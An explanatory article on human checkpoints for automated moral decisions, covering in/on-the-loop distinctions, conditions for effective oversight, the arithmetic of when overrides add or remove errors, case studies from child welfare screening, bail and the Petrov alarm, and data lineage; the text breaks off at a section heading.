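# Human Review of AI Moral Decisions: What a Person Must Know to Judge an Automated Recommendation

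## What a human checkpoint is and what it is for

In human review of AI decisions, an automated system proposes or takes an action, and a person has the power to approve, change or stop it. Such review is most common where a mistake can harm or wrong someone, as in medicine, hiring, welfare and war. A *human checkpoint* is the point at which the system's output takes effect only if a person approves it or does not stop it. This person is the *reviewer*, who may be a caseworker, doctor, operator or officer.

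In Douglas County, Colorado, for example, small teams of child protection caseworkers read each incoming report of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether it calls for an investigation. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could open a program that gave the child a score from 1 to 20. The score predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within 24 months. That likelihood is under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. The team discussed the report and reached a view before they looked at the score and made a final decision.

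A score like this is a *recommendation* in the broad sense of an output that proposes an action or leans towards one. To *override* a recommendation is to refuse or change it. The team faces a *moral decision*, one that affects someone's life, rights or welfare and requires weighing one person's interests against another's. An investigation may protect a child from injury, but it also brings the state into the home of parents who may have done nothing wrong.

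The researchers found only two reports on which a high score changed the team's mind. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to press colleagues about a child's cuts, which could have come from scratching or abuse. In the other, after a score of 20, the team alerted colleagues who already had an open file on the child.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when nothing takes effect without their contribution, *on the loop* when the system goes ahead by default but the person can still prevent or change the result, and *out of the loop* when they can do neither. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two this way, and liken the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The difference depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A reviewer whose sign-off is compulsory is therefore in the loop even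 if they sign every form unread, while one who has only a short window for a veto is on the loop, however closely they watch. An older and influential scale of automation treats these as neighbouring steps. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels, although the scale presents the change as one more increment.

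The same person can hold several of these positions towards one machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that requires its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence the emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

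The Douglas County teams are in the loop by this test, since no report moves forward or closes without them. The arrangement in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is less clear-cut. Intake staff there have used a similar score since August 2016, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS). Staff make the decision there too, but the highest scores set the default to "investigate", and a supervisor who disagrees must override it. This puts the supervisor somewhat closer to being on the loop. The county uses the score only at this checkpoint. Investigators who later visit the family never see it, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024).

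Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020), in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, classify the system instead of the person, using three types. Decision support systems offer information or a suggestion and leave the final decision to a human. Semi-autonomous systems run themselves most of the time and pass control to an operator when a situation looks too complex. Autonomous systems decide in all circumstances.

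The two vocabularies correspond only roughly. A decision support system normally puts its user in the loop, but a semi-autonomous system moves its operator from one position to another during the work. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues say this handover is the special difficulty of semi-autonomous systems. The operator has to be alert at that moment and know enough to take over, yet the better the machine works on its own, the more used the operator gets to doing nothing. Designers also have to decide in advance what the machine does if it tries to hand over control and nobody takes it.

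The term "human in the loop" now usually refers to adding human discretion, but it came from military engineering, where the aim was to keep that discretion to a minimum. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the phrase in print to a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the thinking behind it to studies of missile fire control a few years earlier. Those studies treated the operator as a component. Operators adapt to badly designed equipment, which makes their behaviour hard to put into equations, so the researchers Birmingham and Taylor wanted the operator's part to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". They did not use the phrase to mean watching over the machine for safety, which was a separate job. "Man out of the loop" was a catch phrase by 1963, while the earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found dates from 2000.

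Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the "in the loop" metaphor for most decision systems. In everyday use, a person kept "in the loop" receives news and normally does nothing about it. In engineering, a control loop carries instructions back to the machine, but these systems have no such return path. The phrase can therefore suggest safety where nobody has shown that the person makes any difference, a use that Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Baum and Laux's definitions answer half of this complaint by specifying the person's position. As Baum and Laux acknowledge, the definitions don't establish whether the person achieves anything from that position.

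### Three purposes that are easy to confuse

What the person should achieve depends on the checkpoint's purpose. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing a process down, and serving as a "warm body". For moral decisions, the three most important purposes are catching errors, supplying moral judgement, and ensuring that someone is answerable.

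Catching errors is the purpose researchers have studied most. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system, and measures its success by whether harms become less likely and less severe. It describes three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the second, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones unchanged, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

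Human reviewers also contribute moral judgement, because a recommendation can rest on correct facts and still propose the wrong thing. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues borrow a distinction between a "problem", which has a clear owner and a clear goal, and a "mess", a tangle of problems with different owners in which solving one alters the others. A system can optimise a solution to a problem, but somebody still has to decide which problem in the mess deserves solving, and on whose behalf. The Douglas County teams made some of these decisions when they closed four reports because social workers were already in touch with the family or a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. Even if the scores were accurate about the risk in all four cases, a new investigation might have added nothing.

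Being answerable means owing other people reasons for what happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a strict form of answerability, which holds whether or not the person was at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The paper's example is a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour. She sets its rules beforehand but cannot read each message before it goes out. If the agent discloses something confidential, on this view she must still answer for it, even though she caught no error and exercised no judgement about that message.

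So a checkpoint may serve one purpose well and another badly. A radiologist may find every bleed that a scan-reading tool missed, while nobody asks whether the hospital ranks its patients fairly. A caseworker may carefully weigh the interests of parents and child but be reading the wrong family's file. The most troubling mismatch is an official whose name is on every decision but who never had the means to question one. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control because they make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which takes a technical approach, likewise warns that these set-ups can fail in ways the human does not control, and says the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

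Calling someone a reviewer does not reliably make them feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than participants who had one.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A checkpoint can reduce risk only if the reviewer is able to reduce it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on computer science, psychology, law and philosophy to identify four things the reviewer needs: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

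*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Without it, a reviewer who notices a harm cannot prevent it. The amount of power needed depends on the task. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone checking a ranking of university applicants may only need to be free to disregard it and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or the chance to object in a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default.

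*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the decision situation. A reviewer with a working stop button also has to know when to press it and what will happen if they do. This knowledge need not be perfect, and it sometimes includes social and cultural norms, because a reviewer who doesn't know them can't see certain risks.

*Self-control* is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and then carry it out. Exhaustion or tedium can destroy it. If watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even though the reviewer has the power and training to act. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds coercion as another cause, since a reviewer who acts under threat is carrying out somebody else's decision. Sterz and colleagues still count a split-second reflex as self-controlled, such as when a worker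 hits the stop button just before a robot would injure a coworker.

The last requirement is *fitting intentions*, because a capable reviewer may not want to do the job. For example, a racist who supervises an admissions system may deliberately override its high rankings of applicants of colour. Ordinary conflicts of duty can have a similar but milder effect. A personnel manager who must both check a hiring tool for unfairness and invite only the best candidates will hesitate to correct the tool if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Designers cannot screen out bad motives, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work makes good motives more likely.

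Sterz and colleagues conclude from these conditions that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They hold that a person is morally responsible for something if the person has the power to affect it, knows enough about the situation, and can choose a course of action and follow it through. These are the same as the first three conditions for effectiveness, and the only remaining condition is fitting intentions.

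Under this formula, a reviewer who lacks the power or the knowledge to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility. This is compatible with the strict answerability of Baum, Kiener and colleagues, which requires no fault, if the duty to answer falls on whoever had the chance to take precautions. That will often be the manager who bought the system and set the reviewer's workload.

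Sterz and colleagues say they deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because effectiveness comes in degrees and different settings demand different amounts. A more serious problem is that the four conditions describe the reviewer and not the results, so an employer could confirm all four on paper without knowing whether the reviewer prevents anything. The outcome measure of Gaube and colleagues is therefore the better test of a checkpoint, and the four conditions are more useful for working out why a checkpoint has failed it.

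### What the reviewer has to know

The Douglas County teams met the power condition reasonably well. They made the screening decision, though a supervisor could overturn it, and one team worried that this would happen "because of the score". They also showed little *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it, which is a problem at many other checkpoints. They were weaker on epistemic access. For a recommendation about a particular person, that condition involves four questions, and a reviewer can know a lot about one and nothing about the others.

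In this case the caseworkers knew far more than the program. The score was not based on the report in front of them, so it could not reflect a fresh injury, a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. The teams also considered who had made the report, and trusted a nurse or a police officer more than an adult in the middle of a custody dispute. In one instance they suspected that the program had counted old allegations against a biological parent the child no longer stayed with overnight, and had missed the step-parent the child was staying with.

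The program drew on 460 predictors from child welfare and public benefit records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, yet some admitted that they did not know which records went into the score. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise it, but the program did not use parents' criminal records. A team that dismissed a high score as the result of an old conviction would have been correcting for something the score did not include.

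A reviewer needs to know how the system behaves. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues point out that a system is reliable only within the range of situations on which its developers trained it. The developers of the Douglas County program used records from the rest of the Denver area but none from Douglas County itself, so its accuracy there needed to be checked. The caseworkers thought that alcohol abuse and allegations involving young children strongly affected its output, but they had no way to find out whether they were right.

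A reviewer needs to know which values the recommendation applies. The Douglas County program predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, but a child can suffer serious harm without being removed. Allegheny County DHS describes its score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but that model also predicts removal, so a reviewer who takes the description literally will misread the score.

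Someone must also decide how much risk justifies an investigation. Even at a score of 20, the child has a 65 percent chance of staying at home, and records cannot determine whether the remaining 35 percent is enough to investigate. The program displayed the percentage for every score, so the teams could have agreed on how much risk would lead them to act, but Eiermann and colleagues found no such discussion in the transcripts. The caseworkers talked only about the score, and one of them, given a score of 12, called it "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

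## When a reviewer removes more errors than they add

A reviewer who can override a system can correct its mistakes but can also overturn correct recommendations. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Whether they do depends on their skill and on how often the system is wrong, so a reviewer who improves one system's decisions may worsen those of a more accurate system.

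### The arithmetic of a choice between two options

Suppose a system recommends one of two options, such as investigating a report or closing it, and exactly one of them is right. The system's error rate, e, is the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The *detection rate*, h, is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The *false override rate*, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always removes an error, and overriding a correct one always adds an error.

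Two groups of errors remain after review. The reviewer misses some of the system's errors, which make up e(1 − h) of all cases, and overturns some correct recommendations, which make up (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is the sum:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is e, so review helps only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer removes an error, and the right side is the share in which they add one. The condition holds exactly when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are correct.

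The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 recommendations when the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors (h = 0.6) and overrides 5 percent of correct recommendations (f = 0.05).

| System error rate | Errors before review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 7.7% | 77 | 46 | 46 | 77 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |

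This reviewer catches most errors and rarely objects without cause, but can still add more errors than they remove if the system is usually right. In 1,000 recommendations with a system error rate of 5 percent, review raises the number of errors from 50 to about 68, because there are only 50 wrong recommendations to fix and 950 correct ones that the reviewer might wrongly reject. At an error rate of 20 percent, the same reviewer reduces errors from 200 to 120. Review by this person reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above 1 in 13, or about 7.7 percent.

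A more accurate system therefore needs a reviewer who wrongly overrides it less often. At an error rate of 1 percent, this reviewer would have to wrongly override fewer than one in 165 correct recommendations to avoid making things worse. If an agency upgrades its software without changing its review procedure, a reviewer who used to reduce errors overall can start increasing them while behaving exactly as before.

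Restraint is partly a matter of choice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, treats checking as signal detection. This theory separates how well a person can tell right from wrong recommendations from how readily they raise an alarm. The first quantity, called sensitivity, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. The reviewer in the table has a sensitivity of about 1.9. They can keep that sensitivity and still decide to object more often or less often.

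If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a correct one, where e is the system's error rate. The threshold is 4 times for a system with a 20 percent error rate and 19 times for one with a 5 percent error rate. If the reviewer in the table adopted the stricter rule for the 5 percent system, they would catch only 27 percent of the errors but wrongly override just 0.6 percent of correct recommendations, on the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width. The final decisions would include about 42 errors, compared with 50 under no review and 68 under the reviewer's old habits. To set the right threshold, the reviewer has to know roughly how often the system is wrong.

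A detection rate is hard to measure because somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong. Testers can solve this by planting errors among test cases, but such tests usually contain few errors, so a perfect result may be luck. *Measuring the Human Contribution* suggests a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors before dividing. Four catches out of four then give a rate of 90 percent instead of 100.

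### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true of a moral decision. Let M be the harm done when a wrong recommendation takes effect, and F the harm done by a false override. Review is then worth having, leaving aside what it costs to run, if

e × h × M > (1 − e) × f × F

In the 5 percent example, the reviewer removes 30 errors and adds 47.5, so review is worthwhile once M is more than about 1.6 times F.

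Irreversible acts can easily pass that test. Imagine a system that recommends demolishing 1,000 houses after an earthquake and is wrong about 50 of them. A wrongful demolition can't be undone, while a wrongly spared house stands until an engineer inspects it again. Suppose each wrongful demolition does 10 units of harm and each needless delay does 1. Without review, the total harm is 500 units. With the reviewer from the table, 20 wrongful demolitions and 47.5 needless delays do 247.5 units of harm. The number of errors rises from 50 to about 68, but the harm falls by about half.

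The relative harm of the two errors also changes how readily the reviewer should object. The signal detection formula multiplies the required strength of evidence by F/M, which lowers it from 19 to 1.9, so the reviewer should object on fairly weak grounds. The same reviewer would then spare all but about 14 of the 50 sound houses and delay 94 necessary demolitions. These 108 errors are more than twice as many as with no review, but the total harm falls to about 229 units.

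This argument depends on a mistaken veto doing less harm than a mistaken approval. If an unsafe house may collapse onto its neighbours before the engineer returns, sparing it could be the worse error. In child protection, too, closing a report is sometimes the mistake nobody can undo. Vetoing whenever in doubt is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. It often helps to give reviewers a less harmful way to object, such as pausing a case and asking whoever is responsible for the decision, because this lowers F without requiring reviewers to be right more often.

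### Why the reviewer needs independent information

So far h has been a single number, which assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any error. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching an error depends on how detectable it is, on the reviewer's ability, and on whether the available interventions work. The same reviewer can therefore have a high detection rate for one kind of error and a rate near zero for another.

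Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors come from bad data that the reviewer also relies on, such as a stale record. The reviewer catches 5 percent of these, or 1.5. The other 20 are visible in the case itself, perhaps because the reviewer is meeting the person described in the file, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of them, or 16. The reviewer therefore catches 17.5 of the 50 errors, a detection rate of 35 percent. With false overrides still at 5 percent, the break-even error rate rises from 7.7 to 12.5 percent.

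More checking of the same kind barely improves this. If a second person read the same file, and their lapses were independent of the first person's, the two together would catch about 3 of the 30 data errors. If the first reviewer instead called the family's school, and this raised their detection rate for data errors to 50 percent, they would catch 15, and the overall rate would be 62 percent.

The phone call supplies *independent information*, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer has and the system did not use. This may be a fact the system never had or a separate source for something it got wrong. A second reader does not necessarily bring any independent information.

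Some errors only become visible across many cases. A caseworker who sees one family at a time is unlikely to notice that scores for one neighbourhood have been drifting upwards for months. For such errors, Gaube and colleagues recommend adding "systemic" oversight, in which developers or auditors review aggregate results and can retrain or redesign the system.

### Caseworkers with better records than the program

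A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers observe the effect of independent information on staff decisions. After the county launched its screening program, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so staff sometimes saw a risk score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data ran to December 2017 and covered 11,802 reports on which staff had discretion.

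Staff were more likely to go against a score when it was wrong. The program labelled some cases as mandatory investigations, and only a supervisor could agree to close them. Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases with this label, but 57 percent of those that should not have had it. The difference was larger when the program underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of the underestimated cases and about 30 percent of the rest. Inflated scores were harder to spot, and the researchers saw a clear difference only in the highest range.

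The extra investigations seem to have been justified. In the same 11 to 15 range, more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent of the others. The county does not show investigators the score, so the score could not have influenced them directly.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well mainly because they could still hear the allegation and open the underlying records. Staff could see a family's true history where the program read zeros. They had also made these decisions without a score before, and the researchers wonder whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

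These results are an imperfect measure of the detection rate. The recalculated score is what the program would have shown without the fault, and it can still be a poor guide to a child's safety. Staff closed 34 percent of mandatory cases, but not all of those closures were false overrides, because a family with a correctly calculated high score may not need another visit. The study shows that staff could often compensate for a fault that left their own records intact. If the records had been wrong, staff would have read the same mistakes as the program.

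*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tracked what happened to the children in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. The trial took place in another US county, where teams of about five workers decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score based on past child welfare records. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in this group, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

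The workers' notes suggest that the score freed them to think about matters the program did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. They did not simply investigate more families with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better than the score alone would have done. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the county could not legally or practically let the program decide alone, so the researchers had to reconstruct what would have happened.

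### Petrov and the missile alarm

The best-known override of a computer warning also relied on information from outside the computer. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when satellites reported an American missile launch. Four more reports followed. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system gave the alert its "highest" level of reliability. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

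Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. Radar operators told him that they had registered no missiles, although the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed nearly 30 security checks so easily. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), he believed that the United States would start a war with a massive strike, not with five missiles. The satellite software had no information about American strategy to check its readings against.

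Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues calculate that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Further readings from the same angle would have repeated the error, much as a second reader of a faulty file repeats the first reader's mistake. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different direction, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

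It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with it. Other command centres above his would have assessed the alarm before Soviet leaders acted on it, and Forden and colleagues say it is unclear what the launch arrangements were at the time. His success is also little evidence of how reliable such a checkpoint is, because one correct override gives neither a detection rate nor a false override rate. He put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and thought that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the warning on, so a different officer on the same shift might have had a very different detection rate.

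### Judges who made outcomes worse

Bail judges also have information that the algorithm lacks, but most of them use it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judge makes the final decision, and the law lets the judge consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. This makes bail an unusually clean test, because a judge cannot justify an override by appealing to another goal.

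The judges often overrode the algorithm. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that from October 2016 to March 2020 they detained 12 percent of the low-risk defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54 percent of the high-risk defendants it would have detained.

Some of these overrides may only show that a judge tolerates more or less risk than the algorithm's designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

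On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining one in ten beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cautions that the sample was small, with 62 judges.

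The good and bad judges had similar backgrounds, except that the bad ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the good judges said they gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. The bad judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race, and too much to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the bad judges became much more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants.

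Reviewers therefore need independent information to catch certain errors, but it can also give them reasons to overturn correct recommendations. In the formula, it may raise f as well as h. A reviewer needs to know which of the extra facts are relevant to the outcome.

The bail results fit a broader pattern. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that people discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones, and cites the Allegheny findings as a contrary case. The caseworkers had some advantages over the judges. Many of the errors they faced came from a fault they could detect using their own records, whereas a judge has to predict better than a working algorithm. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams also made the decisions, and the researchers suggest that group discussion may have contributed to the results.

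### What experiments show about people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

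The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison matters more for deciding whether to add a human checkpoint to an accurate system. It is easy to show that people improve when they get advice from a good system, but that doesn't establish whether the system's decisions improve when people can overrule them.

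When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent.

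In terms of the error formula, people added four more errors per hundred than they removed with the hotel reviews. With the birds, they cut the AI's errors from 27 per hundred to 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, a detection rate of at least 63 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

Those experiments mostly predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 results draw on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, but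 it remains negative (g = −0.20) without eight outliers.

An average across such different tasks cannot show whether a particular human check works. Most of the experiments also measured task performance, while a reviewer of moral decisions may need to weigh interests that no accuracy score includes. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that a human check can only help, and the strongest evidence for adding one is needed where the system is already better than the reviewer.

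What the AI shows reviewers may also affect how well they judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked factual claims with an AI assistant, on items where the AI was not very confident. The versions of the assistant that people relied on too heavily helped most when the AI was right and reduced accuracy most when it was wrong. Showing people only the evidence the AI had gathered, with the search results, raised accuracy from 61.5 to 79.3 percent on items the AI had judged correctly and did not lower it on the others. This gives reviewers evidence to reason from without a verdict to follow, and the evidence may be sound even if the AI's conclusion is wrong.

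### How much the reviewer can change

The error formula assumes that every override produces the right decision, but at many checkpoints the reviewer can only stop the system, or has to find a better answer among many. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Chiodo and colleagues, sorts checkpoints by how much the person's input can alter the result. It borrows from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can compute, and treats the person as an outside source that the machine can query. A query counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, and being able to halt the machine does not count.

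*Trivial monitoring* has no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it, but cannot change what it produces. *Endpoint action* has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. *Involved interaction* has more than one, with no fixed limit, and the machine and the person pass the work back and forth. A route planner can illustrate all three. It may offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with the driver from the first decision about when and where to travel.

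This classification is separate from the distinction between being in and on the loop. An official who must sign each recommendation or send it back unsigned is in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition, but the checkpoint is still trivial monitoring if the official can contribute only a signature.

Trivial monitoring can prevent a harmful act if stopping in time is possible and safe, but it cannot repair a bad plan or supply a missing one. The reviewer only needs to recognise an error, not to know the right answer. Chiodo and colleagues put the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 in this category. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not recognise them as a person crossing away from a designated crossing. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time. The driver was looking away, but even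 an attentive driver could not have acted on that warning in time.

Endpoint action lets the reviewer replace a wrong answer, and this is the position of the Allegheny staff. Where there are more than two options, the replacement can be wrong too. If r is the chance that the reviewer's replacement is right, the condition for review to help becomes

e × h × r > (1 − e) × f

For the reviewer in the table, the break-even error rate rises from 7.7 percent to about 14 percent when r = 0.5. The reviewer also depends on what the system presents at the end. For example, a doctor choosing among three proposed treatments may not realise that the system discarded a fourth because of a mistaken allergy record.

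In an involved interaction, the reviewer can correct a premise before the system builds on it. The Douglas County team that suspected the program had overlooked a child's step-parent could only discount the score. With an interactive program, they could have entered the step-parent and requested a new score. Splitting a decision into steps also makes it manageable. A person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but nobody could choose from a list of the 2²⁰ (more than a million) outcomes those answers define.

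Chiodo and colleagues consider involved interaction the most promising type for safety, but they warn that fatigue and bias can build up over many exchanges, that the system may adapt to the user in unintended ways, and that many small contributions may hardly affect the result. Their case for it is mostly theoretical, and experimental support is still limited. In the 2026 results from Vaccaro and colleagues, dividing a task between person and AI was associated with better combined performance, but the results do not establish that the division caused the improvement.

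## Where the data came from: tracing a recommendation to its sources

Checking a recommendation against a file achieves little if the system read the same file. To tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent, a reviewer has to know where both came from. *Data lineage* is a record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what people or programs did to it before the system used it. With a good lineage, a reviewer can trace a score or a target back to the observation behind it and see how old that observation is.

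### One record on its way to the screen

Suppose a neighbour calls a child protection hotline in 2021 to say that a four-year-old is alone in a flat. Five years later someone makes an unrelated report about the same family, and a program that reads old records gives the child a score of 17 out of 20. Records in real agencies pass through similar steps.

The call-taker may mishear the flat number when recording a report, or leave out that the neighbour and the mother have been fighting about noise for a year. A reviewer can sometimes catch these mistakes by reading the original note. But there are no notes on cases that nobody reported, such as a family in a detached house whose neighbours hear nothing.

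A clerk then labels the call. The menu has no entry for "babysitter arrived twenty minutes late", so the clerk picks "neglect: lack of supervision". The reviewer can see the mismatch only if the note about the call is still attached to the label.

Next a script cleans the data by removing duplicates, standardising dates and filling in blanks. The investigator closed the case within a day and left the outcome field empty, so the script fills in "unknown", which the model will count as an allegation nobody ruled out. In Allegheny County, a technical fault likewise produced zeros that looked like ordinary data and distorted scores. Staff there could compensate because they could open the records themselves.

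When the agency merges its files with jail records, it matches people by name and date of birth. The mother shares both with another woman, so the merge adds that woman's conviction to the mother's file. If the screen lists the linked records, the reviewer may notice an address where the mother never lived, which a total alone would not show.

A stored record can become wrong without anyone changing it. The father in this file, for example, moved out in 2023. A reviewer can allow for such changes if the screen shows when somebody last confirmed who lives in the home.

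Finally, the model turns the history into a few numbers, such as "three earlier allegations", and combines them into a score. The babysitter, the blank field and the other woman's conviction all went into the score of 17, and nobody can separate them by looking at it.

Small fault rates add up over such a path. If each of these six steps independently introduces a fault into 2 percent of records, about 11 percent contain at least one fault by the time they affect a score (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11).

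The neighbour's call can influence the score in two ways. During development, the program may have learned from this call and many thousands of others how strongly an allegation of neglect predicts removal from home. In that role the call is *training data*, which shapes how a system behaves in general. When the program scores this child, it retrieves the same call from the family's history and uses it as *reference data*, a stored record that describes a particular case.

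A single miscoded call hardly affects training. But if clerks across the county record late babysitters as neglect, the program learns a distorted pattern, and a reviewer who looks at one family will see nothing odd. In the reference data, one bad record can change a family's score a great deal, but the reviewer has a fair chance of finding it.

Military targeting depends on both kinds of data. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, the US military's Maven program recognised objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are too old to describe the program today. Better training data could improve Maven's accuracy, but it would not correct a database that still describes a building as a naval facility years after it became a school.

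### Faults of origin, processing, aggregation and post-processing

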